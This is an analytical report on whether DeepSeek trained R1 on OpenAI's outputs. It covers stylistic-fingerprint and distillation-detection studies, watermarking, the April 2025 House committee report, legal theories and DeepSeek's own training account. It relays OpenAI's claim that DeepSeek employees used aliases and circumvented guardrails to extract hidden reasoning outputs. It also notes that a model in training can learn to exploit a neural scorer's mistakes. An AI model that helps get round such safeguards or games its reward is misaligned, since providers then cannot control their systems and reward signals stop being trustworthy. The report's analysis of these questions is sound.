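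Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, produced the figure that looks worst for DeepSeek. Its paper, *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025), describes three classifiers of different designs, trained on text from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's). Copyleaks attributed a text to a family only when all three classifiers agreed. They disagreed on about 1% of 200,000 new texts from the same families, and their agreed answers had a precision of 99.88%. Copyleaks then gave 13,000 prompts to each of four models that had not been used to train the classifiers.

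| Model | Texts attributed to OpenAI | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 100% |

The result for R1 is striking because the results for the other three models show that the classifiers did not simply label everything unfamiliar as OpenAI's. But Copyleaks measured the 99.88% on texts whose real author was one of the four options, so the figure does not apply to R1. None of the options was right for R1, and the classifiers could only pick the family it most resembled. Digital Journal blurred this distinction by reporting that the method had accurately identified texts from "both known and unknown AI models". Bitton and colleagues were more careful, writing of "strong stylistic similarity" and saying that its causes were an open question. They acknowledged that they had not investigated which features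 of the text drove the result. They also do not say whether the R1 texts included its reasoning traces.

Phi-4's result casts doubt on the table as a measure of distillation. If Lee and colleagues are right that Microsoft built Phi-4 to learn from GPT models, it should have matched OpenAI at least as well as R1 did, but it hardly matched at all. Mixtral and Grok-1 are weak comparisons because they came out in December 2023 and March 2024, so their training data probably contained less chatbot text from the web than V3's did.

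Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how similar two models' answers were in style, logic and content. For similarity to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, V3 averaged 4.10, an earlier GPT-4o 4.24, Claude 3.74 and Llama 3.63. On mathematics alone, however, V3 scored 4.13, about the same as Claude (4.11) and Doubao (4.13), two of the models the researchers considered least distilled.

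The test of R1 used o1-preview as the reference, again on mathematics. R1 scored 4.68, level with OpenAI's o1-mini and above the full version of o1, which scored 4.50. The small models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 took the same test with R1 as the reference, and they scored only between 3.24 and 3.78. If models known to be distilled score that low against their teacher, R1's 4.68 must reflect a good deal besides distillation. Part of the reason is probably that strong models reach the same correct solutions by similar steps.

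Models that resemble the leading American ones have since become common. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the strongest current models could name the laboratory behind stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models. The best of them were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason but did not test it.

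These tests also rely on a model's style being more fixed than it is. Tian had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash take over conversations that Claude Sonnet had begun. In ordinary conversations, a classifier correctly identified 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Claude's. After a handover, it identified only 72%, because DeepSeek had drifted towards the style of the earlier turns.

### R1-0528 and Google's Gemini

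In late May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, without disclosing where its training data came from. Sam Paech, a developer in Melbourne who builds tests of "emotional intelligence" for AI models, wrote on X that the new version favoured words and expressions similar to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DeepSeek may have used Google's Gemini to train its latest model* (Wiggers, 2025) reported the claim and a second developer's observations, but cautioned that the match in vocabulary was "not a smoking gun".

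Claims like Paech's rest on counting words. The tester gives several models the same prompts, counts the words and short phrases in their answers, and sets aside those that every model uses about equally often. This leaves a list of the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, and two models with similar lists may have learned from the same text. Sun and colleagues used a version of this method on their five chat models. They gave more weight to words and two-word phrases that were frequent in an answer but rare in the whole collection, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict which chat model had written the answer. Terms typical of ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while those typical of Claude included "according to" and "based on". Using only these weighted words and phrases, the statistical model identified the right chat model 85.5% of the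 time.

Vocabulary can therefore identify the model that wrote a text, but identifying a model's teacher is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to infer students' teachers from a fixed list of candidates and found that overlap in word sequences was unreliable on its own. The order in which a model tends to arrange nouns, verbs and other parts of speech carried over from teacher to student more dependably.

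Paech's observation still has one advantage over the tests of the original R1, because it concerns a change between versions. If DeepSeek kept the same base model for the update, any new preference for Gemini's vocabulary must have come from later training rather than from the web text used to train the base model. Gemini's outputs are an obvious possible source, but DeepSeek could also have bought new data or changed what it rewarded. Because Gemini is Google's model, the claim is relevant to OpenAI's accusation only as a hint about how DeepSeek works in general.

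### How far a match in style should move a reader

R1 could resemble OpenAI's models for several reasons. DeepSeek could have queried those models and trained on the answers, or bought or downloaded a dataset that someone else had made with them. Its web data could also have contained enough ChatGPT text to affect R1's style.

Sun and colleagues showed that developers can use an existing dataset to give two models much the same style without querying ChatGPT themselves. They fine-tuned the base models of Llama and Gemma on UltraChat, a ready-made collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. This cut a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

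A worked example shows what a match is worth. The figures in it are invented, and readers can substitute their own. Suppose that before seeing any test, someone thinks it 30% likely that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs itself, 20% likely that it used another party's dataset, 40% likely that only web text was involved, and 10% likely that no OpenAI text mattered at all. Suppose also that training on OpenAI's outputs produces a strong match 80% of the time, whoever collected them, and that web text alone produces one 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of deliberate collection after a match is

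$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.24}{0.565} \approx 42\%$$

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of a match if true | After a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek collected the outputs itself | 30% | 80% | 42% |
| DeepSeek used someone else's dataset | 20% | 80% | 28% |
| Only web text | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| No OpenAI text that mattered | 10% | 5% | 1% |

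The match makes it almost certain that text from OpenAI's models reached R1 somehow, since the probability that none did (the last row) falls from 10% to 1%. It supports the accusation itself much less strongly, raising its probability only from 30% to 42%.

The result depends heavily on how often web text alone produces a match, which nobody has measured. If it does so 80% of the time, the probability of deliberate collection rises only to 33%. If it never does, the probability rises to 59%. It cannot go much higher on these starting assumptions, because a bought dataset contains the same kind of text as one that DeepSeek collected itself, so a match leaves the odds between those two explanations at three to two. The calculation also cannot simply be repeated for each new study. Copyleaks and Lee and colleagues measured much the same property of R1, so a second match adds far less evidence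 than the first.

### Results that could separate the explanations

Because DeepSeek has published V3-Base, anyone can use it to test the web-text explanation. If the resemblance to OpenAI's models is already present in V3-Base, it came from the large body of text that DeepSeek used for initial training, but if it appears only in V3 or R1, it came from data selected for later training.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a method on this principle. Most of the researchers are at Berkeley, and one works at OpenAI. They take text $y$ that a possible teacher wrote in response to a prompt $x$, and calculate

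$$f = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to the text, $S$ is the suspected student and $R$ is an earlier version of it. A high score means that the later model finds the text more likely than the earlier one did. The method then picks the candidate teacher whose text gained most.

Subtracting the earlier version's probabilities matters because some text is easy for any model to predict, so a student's raw probabilities can point to the wrong teacher. Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. With four candidate teachers, raw probabilities identified the right one for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other students. With the subtraction, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students.

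The researchers also applied their method to models with disputed histories, and report new evidence about possible distillation involving R1, Alibaba's QwQ and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Among the candidate teachers, R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B. They validated the method on the simple case in which a developer uses a single teacher's outputs in a final round of fine-tuning. R1 is a harder case because it went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

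Rawat and colleagues found another clue, specific to OpenAI's reasoning models. Both o1 and o3 produce an unusually large number of characters outside the basic ASCII set, which covers unaccented English letters and common punctuation, and so do models distilled from them. This trait could be more informative than general style because OpenAI released o1-preview only in September 2024, so the web pages that DeepSeek gathered for V3 can have contained very little of its text. If R1 showed the trait and V3-Base did not, neither web text nor a dataset made with GPT-4 would explain it well.

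Better detectors may not show how a developer obtained a teacher model's text. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trained a separate stand-in model on each suspect model's text and compared how the stand-ins routed text among their internal sub-networks. With R1 as the known teacher, it identified distilled students with 100% accuracy. But like the other methods, it looks for a teacher's influence, which is the same whether the student's developer collected the text or bought it.

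The teacher's owner could learn more by watermarking the model's text, which means subtly biasing its choice of words according to a secret key. The owner can later check whether a suspected student has inherited the bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a study of this kind of detection, found that students trained on watermarked reasoning traces did about as well at mathematics as a student trained on clean ones, so a developer would have little reason to notice the watermark. If the owner used a different key for each account, a match would also show which account had supplied the text. But the owner has to add the watermark before the text leaves its servers, so this method can't help with R1 unless OpenAI was already watermarking in 2024. Rawat and colleagues add that further training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

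None of these methods is likely to catch a developer who used OpenAI's models only as graders. Without a watermark, investigators need account evidence to tell whether a company queried OpenAI's models itself or bought their outputs from someone else.

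## OpenAI's evidence in the April 2025 House committee report

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek had distilled its models. By mid-April, a committee of the US House of Representatives had called this "highly likely", based largely on OpenAI's own claims. Between those dates, OpenAI passed up an obvious opportunity to raise the accusation with the White House.

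### The submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 15 pages of proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in them that R1 mattered mainly for what it showed about the race with China. He thought its reasoning was impressive but "at best on par with several US models", and took the model as a sign that America's lead was small and shrinking.

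Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He compared it to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. He asked the government to override state AI laws, revise export controls, protect training on copyrighted material, support new data centres and power lines, and buy more AI for its own use. He also suggested that security rules could protect American technology in friendly countries' data centres by banning Chinese models that violate privacy or create a risk of intellectual property theft. Such a ban could have hurt DeepSeek directly.

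Lehane never mentioned distillation. His examples of theft were model weights and chip designs. He also complained that DeepSeek's models were more willing than others to explain how to steal intellectual property, and took this to reflect the Party's attitude to American rights. That complaint would have been a natural place to add that DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's outputs.

OpenAI may have left out the accusation only because it had not finished its review, or did not want to discuss it in a public document. But the accusation would also have been awkward to make alongside Lehane's argument for fair use. He argued that OpenAI's models do not replicate the works they train on but "extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" from them, and DeepSeek could describe training on OpenAI's outputs in the same words.

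### What OpenAI told the committee

On 16 April the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Most of the report covers DeepSeek's collection of user data, its censorship and its Nvidia chips. About a page covers distillation, with two notes that cite OpenAI's terms of use and a letter from OpenAI. The committee kept the letter on file, and the public has seen only the paragraph quoted in the report.

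OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". It also said that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" that matched the behaviour of its own models, and that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI thought that DeepSeek had probably also used leading open-source models to make synthetic data, which would not be an offence against OpenAI, or against anyone else if the models' licences allowed it.

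Guardrails are measures that stop a model from producing certain outputs. OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning traces private, so it presumably meant that DeepSeek's employees had worded requests to make a model reveal reasoning it should have withheld. This is the most important new claim in the letter. In January, Lambert had thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek trained on o1's traces. OpenAI now said that DeepSeek employees had extracted something of the kind, but did not say how much. "Reasoning outputs" could mean raw traces, the summaries that OpenAI shows to users, or worked solutions from an ordinary chat model. OpenAI also wrote that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, which does not mean that DeepSeek used them.

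OpenAI said more directly that DeepSeek's employees had used its models for grading and data preparation. Grading leaves nothing for outsiders to find in R1's text, but OpenAI could easily recognise it in its own records, since each request would contain an answer for the model to judge. Transforming training data is closer to ordinary distillation, because if an OpenAI model rewrote an example, DeepSeek's model would have trained on the OpenAI model's words.

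OpenAI can read o1's hidden traces, so it could also have compared outputs much better than the public tests of R1's style did. A close match between those traces and R1's could hardly have come from web text. But OpenAI did not say it had compared them. It mentioned "instances" of similarity without giving a rate or saying whether other companies' models showed the same patterns. Some similarity is also likely if two companies use reinforcement learning to train models on the same kinds of problem.

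The committee went further than the quoted part of the letter, writing that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases and bought "dozens of accounts" through "a sophisticated network of international banking channels" to hide their identities and payments. It gave no source for this. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* traced the claim to the committee's meetings with American industry leaders. According to the committee, these leaders had "high confidence" that the claim was true. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, credited that phrase to OpenAI, but the committee attributed it to several leaders and named no company except OpenAI. The committee also did not say which companies had supplied the accounts, so some may not have been OpenAI's.

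| | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the requests | People who "may be linked to DeepSeek" | DeepSeek employees |
| What they obtained | A large amount of data | "Reasoning outputs", grades, and filtered or rewritten training data |
| Number of accounts | Undisclosed | Dozens |
| Amount of text | "Large" | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI models used | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Dates | Autumn 2024 | Undisclosed |
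| Logs or sample requests | None published | None published |

The first row shows the biggest advance, because in January nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft had said publicly that the people behind the traffic worked for DeepSeek. OpenAI did not explain how it had identified them, and the committee did not say whether their accounts were the ones Microsoft had noticed in the autumn.

Dozens of accounts would be enough for serious distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its own small models, and 40 accounts could collect that many at 20,000 answers each. At one answer every ten seconds, each account would need a little over two days. But a team that was only testing a rival's products could also use a few dozen accounts, so the number of accounts is weak evidence of distillation unless we also know how much text they collected.

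OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek, not an American laboratory, was the first company to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's o-series. The committee put this at the end of its case, as though the speed were suspicious. Speed is poor evidence of distillation, since a very good laboratory would also be quick, and OpenAI's own Mark Chen had credited DeepSeek in January with independent discoveries.

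### How the committee reached "highly likely"

The committee said it made its determination after "meetings with a number of U.S. industry leaders". *DeepSeek Unmasked* does not mention any inspection of logs or payment records, any technical expert outside those companies, or any reply from DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not answer Huot-Marchand's requests for comment either. The phrase "highly likely" therefore seems to reflect the American companies' confidence, with little independent checking.

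The committee also expressed more certainty in the executive summary than in the chapter that presents the evidence. The chapter's heading refers to "potential unauthorized distillation", and its first paragraph to "highly likely" distillation that violated terms of service. The next paragraph presents the aliases and accounts as fact. That difference is reasonable, because a provider can observe accounts directly but has to infer what happened in DeepSeek's training. It doesn't explain why the executive summary calls the techniques "unlawful" and says DeepSeek was "stealing".

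Two nearly identical press releases went out the same day. The one on the majority's website, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material. The Democrats' version (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) said "was likely trained".

The committee was also careless in citing its one published document. It quoted a clause 2(f) from OpenAI's December 2024 terms, but the sections of that version are not numbered, and the quoted wording does not appear in it. The March 2023 terms do have a section 2, called "Usage Requirements", but the ban on competing models is in 2(c)(iii). Both versions contain the ban, so the committee's point still holds. But the December terms do not govern the API, and the committee did not say which kind of account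 DeepSeek's employees had used, so it may have cited the wrong contract.

Some journalists objected to the source of the evidence. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* complained that "none other than OpenAI" had influenced the committee, and CyberScoop found the claim ironic given the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. It competes with DeepSeek, it had asked the White House for measures against Chinese AI a month earlier, and the committee recommended that federal agencies stop buying Chinese models.

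However, only OpenAI could see what happened on its accounts, so any investigator would have had to start with OpenAI. The stronger criticism is that the committee apparently went no further. It could have published the whole letter, or obtained and published dates and quantities. It could also have said whether other companies had seen DeepSeek's employees on their own platforms, which would have corroborated OpenAI's account, or were only repeating what they had heard about OpenAI's platform.

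The committee also called R1 an "imitation AI model", which its evidence doesn't support. A month earlier, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that Huot-Marchand quotes, had warned policymakers against reducing DeepSeek's achievements to intellectual property theft and propaganda. It credited DeepSeek with "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own", an assessment that would still be right even if everything in OpenAI's letter were true.

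### Breach of contract

The committee cited no statute to support the word "unlawful". OpenAI's terms are the only rules the chapter mentions, so contract law is the natural place to begin.

OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models seems to cover everything in the letter, including the grading, since a model's verdicts are also outputs. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, agree that unauthorised distillation would probably breach the teacher model's terms. Whether a court would enforce those terms is less clear. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, noted that no company had yet gone further than suspending accounts to enforce such terms, and suspected that the reason was a doubtful legal case.

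Henderson and Lemley's main concern is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on matters that federal law governs. Contract claims come under state law, and copyright is federal. OpenAI probably has no copyright in its models' outputs and gives its customers any rights it does have. If it then uses a contract to control what people do with those outputs, it is arguably creating a private copyright. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, while others may. They add that terms designed to limit competition could fail for other reasons, including antitrust law.

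OpenAI has a stronger claim under its rules about access. Its December 2024 terms require accurate registration details and forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Someone who registers under an alias and gets around a guardrail breaks both rules, regardless of how they later use the text. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant expects rules of this kind to survive preemption much better because they govern conduct, not copying. Variant hopes that distillation will weaken the largest laboratories' hold on AI, so its opinion that they have a strong claim here goes against its own interest.

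A recent federal court decision supports this view. The discussion site Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic for collecting its users' posts, and the court declined to treat Reddit's claims as essentially copyright claims, partly because Reddit complained of bypassed safeguards and misrepresentations as well as copying.

Even so, OpenAI would have to show that the improper access itself caused it a loss. The social network X failed to do this when it sued Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, but dismissed the contract claim because the only harm X alleged came from copying and selling the data. OpenAI would have a similar difficulty, because DeepSeek's employees presumably paid for their accounts and the main harm to OpenAI comes from the competing model.

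The contract also limits what OpenAI could recover from an API customer, because it caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI would surely argue that using aliases shows wilful misconduct. A claim for damages would normally go to a private arbitrator, although OpenAI could ask a court to order an end to the abuse. By April 2025 such an order would have achieved little, since anyone could already download R1.

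### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright is the weakest basis for calling distillation unlawful. The Congressional Research Service notes that US courts have not recognised copyright in works that AI systems create autonomously. OpenAI might rely instead on the copyright in its software, but Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller never sees or copies the code. Sokhansanj thinks patents are no better a basis, since distilling a model does not by itself copy a patented method.

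If the outputs did have copyright protection, DeepSeek could claim fair use, and might quote Lehane in support. That defence might fail. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a court rejected it for a start-up that had copied summaries of legal cases to train a competing research tool. But OpenAI has good reason not to want to defeat a fair use claim, because authors and publishers could use the same ruling against it.

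Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids others to acquire that information by improper means, such as misrepresentation. Anyone with an account can get ordinary chatbot answers, so they are hardly secret. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if a distiller had obtained full private reasoning chains, but says there is no evidence of that.

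This makes OpenAI's vague phrase "reasoning outputs" important. If DeepSeek's employees extracted o1's raw traces, OpenAI could argue that they took something it had deliberately hidden, and could cite the aliases and bypassed guardrails as the improper means. If they obtained only summaries and answers, OpenAI would lose most of that argument. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, fifteen months after the committee quoted the letter, evidently did not think the public evidence established that they had extracted raw traces.

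Some lawyers propose a broader theory that doesn't rely on the traces. According to an argument quoted in an article published by Mondaq, the secret is everything a model has learned at great expense, which its owner offers only through controlled access. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that were available online one at a time. But that case involved a private database, and according to Variant no court has ruled that a model's outputs can stand in for the secrets behind them. OpenAI would also have to link the text DeepSeek took to R1's abilities, which the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects to be difficult.

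### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and violations can carry criminal penalties. An ordinary customer who breaks OpenAI's terms has probably not violated the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it covers entering parts of a computer system that are off limits to a person, but not misusing access the person already has.

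Sokhansanj argues that a distiller may be breaking the law if it returns through false accounts or misrepresented credentials after a provider has shut it out, and considers this more promising than a trade secrets claim. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must prove at least $5,000 in losses. Variant reports that courts disagree about what counts as a loss, with some accepting the cost of investigating the intrusion and others requiring damage to the computers themselves.

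DeepSeek's legal risk depends largely on when its employees opened the accounts. OpenAI said in January that it had revoked the access of accounts that attempted distillation. If DeepSeek employees lost accounts this way and then opened new ones under aliases, OpenAI has a serious computer-misuse claim. If they opened all the accounts at the start to get around OpenAI's exclusion of China, the claim is harder to make. The committee published no dates, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

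On the facts the committee published, OpenAI's best claim is breach of its access rules, because that claim depends only on the false names and the bypassed guardrails. Written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee likewise described infringement claims over distillation as challenging "beyond a breach of contract". The chapter's phrase "violating U.S. companies' terms of service" is therefore fair if OpenAI's letter is accurate. A breach of contract is a civil wrong that few lawyers would call theft, and the committee did not publish enough to show that DeepSeek had broken any statute.

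OpenAI has not tested this evidence in court. No lawsuit has become public since February 2025, when the South China Morning Post reported Altman's remark that the company had no plans to sue. Collecting damages from a company in Hangzhou would be difficult, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that American prosecutors often cannot reach individuals in China either. OpenAI could also lose and give its other customers a ruling that its ban on competing models is unenforceable, a risk it did not take by writing to the committee.

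## DeepSeek's own account of how R1 was trained

DeepSeek did not immediately reply to the Associated Press in January 2025 and did not answer Huot-Marchand in April. Its account is mostly in its technical papers, especially the R1 paper, which has three versions. The first came out with the model in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025, and in January 2026 DeepSeek expanded its original paper with much of the material from the *Nature* version's supplement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a reprint of a *Nature* news story, reports that the referees' comments led DeepSeek to say more about the kinds of data it had used.

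### Web text in the base model

DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base, the model from which it developed R1, only on "plain web pages and e-books", without adding any synthetic text. But it acknowledged in the supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek also said it did not intentionally include OpenAI's text in the "cooldown", the last phase of initial training, when developers often switch to their best data.

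This admission is fairly candid, and it fits the innocent explanation for V3 calling itself ChatGPT. But DeepSeek did not say how many such pages it found or whether it tried to remove them. It did remove other text, deleting about six million documents in mathematics alone because they overlapped with test questions.

The date of the web data matters more than the amount. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that is right, V3-Base cannot have learned anything from o1, and any model output in its training data came from older chat models such as GPT-4. DeepSeek also says that V3-Base was trained on a large amount of "reasoning trace data", but given the cutoff, this must mean material such as worked mathematics and code.

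Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, quotes a DeepSeek policy page in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The page says that DeepSeek also licenses datasets from third parties, which is hard to reconcile with its statement about "plain web pages and e-books". The licensed datasets could be e-books, or DeepSeek could have used them for other models or later stages of training. But they could easily contain text from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not named its suppliers.

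### R1-Zero learned without worked examples

R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek made while developing R1 and released with it. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step. It gave V3-Base a short template that put the reasoning before the answer, and relied on reinforcement learning to develop the model's reasoning.

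In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program scored every attempt. It compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and ran the code for a programming problem against a set of tests. It gave separate credit for following the template. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the scorer, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes.

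The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the 16 attempts receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, then attempt $i$ has the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts follow the template, only four reach the right answer, and a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are instead right, or all wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

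In this procedure, the model learns to imitate only text that it generated itself. People supply only the questions, reference answers and tests, and DeepSeek says it took its mathematics problems exclusively from competitions held before 2023. The only obvious way OpenAI's models could have influenced this stage is through the web text already used to train V3-Base.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The final score is far above o1-preview's and close to the full o1's.

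The model's writing also changed during training, as words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. In one solution that DeepSeek published, the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." This slow change is modest evidence that V3-Base had not been trained on o1's traces, since a model that had would probably have started correcting itself much sooner.

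DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without any exposure to o1's outputs. However, 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9% on AIME 2024, and the experiment does not rule out help from GPT-4's answers, which were already common on the web by August 2024.

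Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total, and describes this as 1.6 passes through its data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the paper's inventory of reinforcement-learning data lists fewer than 90,000 on reasoning. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than for R1. Either way, outsiders can't fully reconstruct even this stage, the simplest one, from the paper.

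### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its solutions were unpleasant to read and mixed English and Chinese within the same solution. It was also poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero to generate training text.

DeepSeek first made a small "cold start" training set. The researchers gathered thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. V3 then tidied the reasoning and wrote a clear final solution. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning traces in a more conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on this set and called the result Dev1.

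DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, adding a reward for keeping to one language, to produce Dev2. Dev2 generated the reasoning examples in the 800,000-example set that DeepSeek also used for its small distilled models. Fine-tuning V3-Base on that set produced Dev3. R1 is therefore partly a distilled model, with one of its earlier versions as the teacher. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

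*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for every stage. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
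| Dev1 | V3-Base, fine-tuned on the cold-start set | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 after reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already within two points of R1 on AIME and beat it on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The later stages mostly raised other scores, by 16 points on LiveCodeBench, 37 on IF-Eval and 63 on AlpacaEval. Text from OpenAI's models could help explain such gains, particularly the last two.

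But DeepSeek trained R1 on text that R1-Zero had generated, mixed with other text, rather than starting from R1-Zero's weights. So R1-Zero's scores are good evidence that DeepSeek had a way to get strong reasoning without o1's traces, but whether R1's reasoning came from that method alone depends on what else was in the fine-tuning data.

### Where OpenAI's outputs could have entered

If DeepSeek had obtained even a modest number of o1's traces, the cold-start set would have been the most effective place to use them, because a small amount of data had a large effect there. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples raised its score to 59.0%.

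The January 2025 paper did not rule that out. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek said it had explored several ways of collecting the data, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification". It did not name the models, which may well have been its own, and it may not have used the results. The enlarged version describes a more definite procedure that relied mainly on R1-Zero, V3 and human annotators. One sentence still says only that "an LLM" rewrote traces, though from the context this was probably V3.

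R1's manner of reasoning also comes from this stage. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek says R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". In its April letter to the House committee, OpenAI had cited R1's "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" as a sign of distillation. If R1 does phrase its reasoning like o1, the most likely sources are the cold-start set and the instructions DeepSeek gave its annotators. The resemblance could then be stylistic and have little to do with how R1 learned to solve problems.

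The data carried over from V3 is a more probable route for OpenAI's text to have entered R1's training. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning set for R1's non-reasoning examples, which included "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an older DeepSeek chat model, V2.5, wrote the responses for non-reasoning tasks and people checked them. This explains where V3's responses came from, but leaves open whether V2.5 had itself been trained on OpenAI's text.

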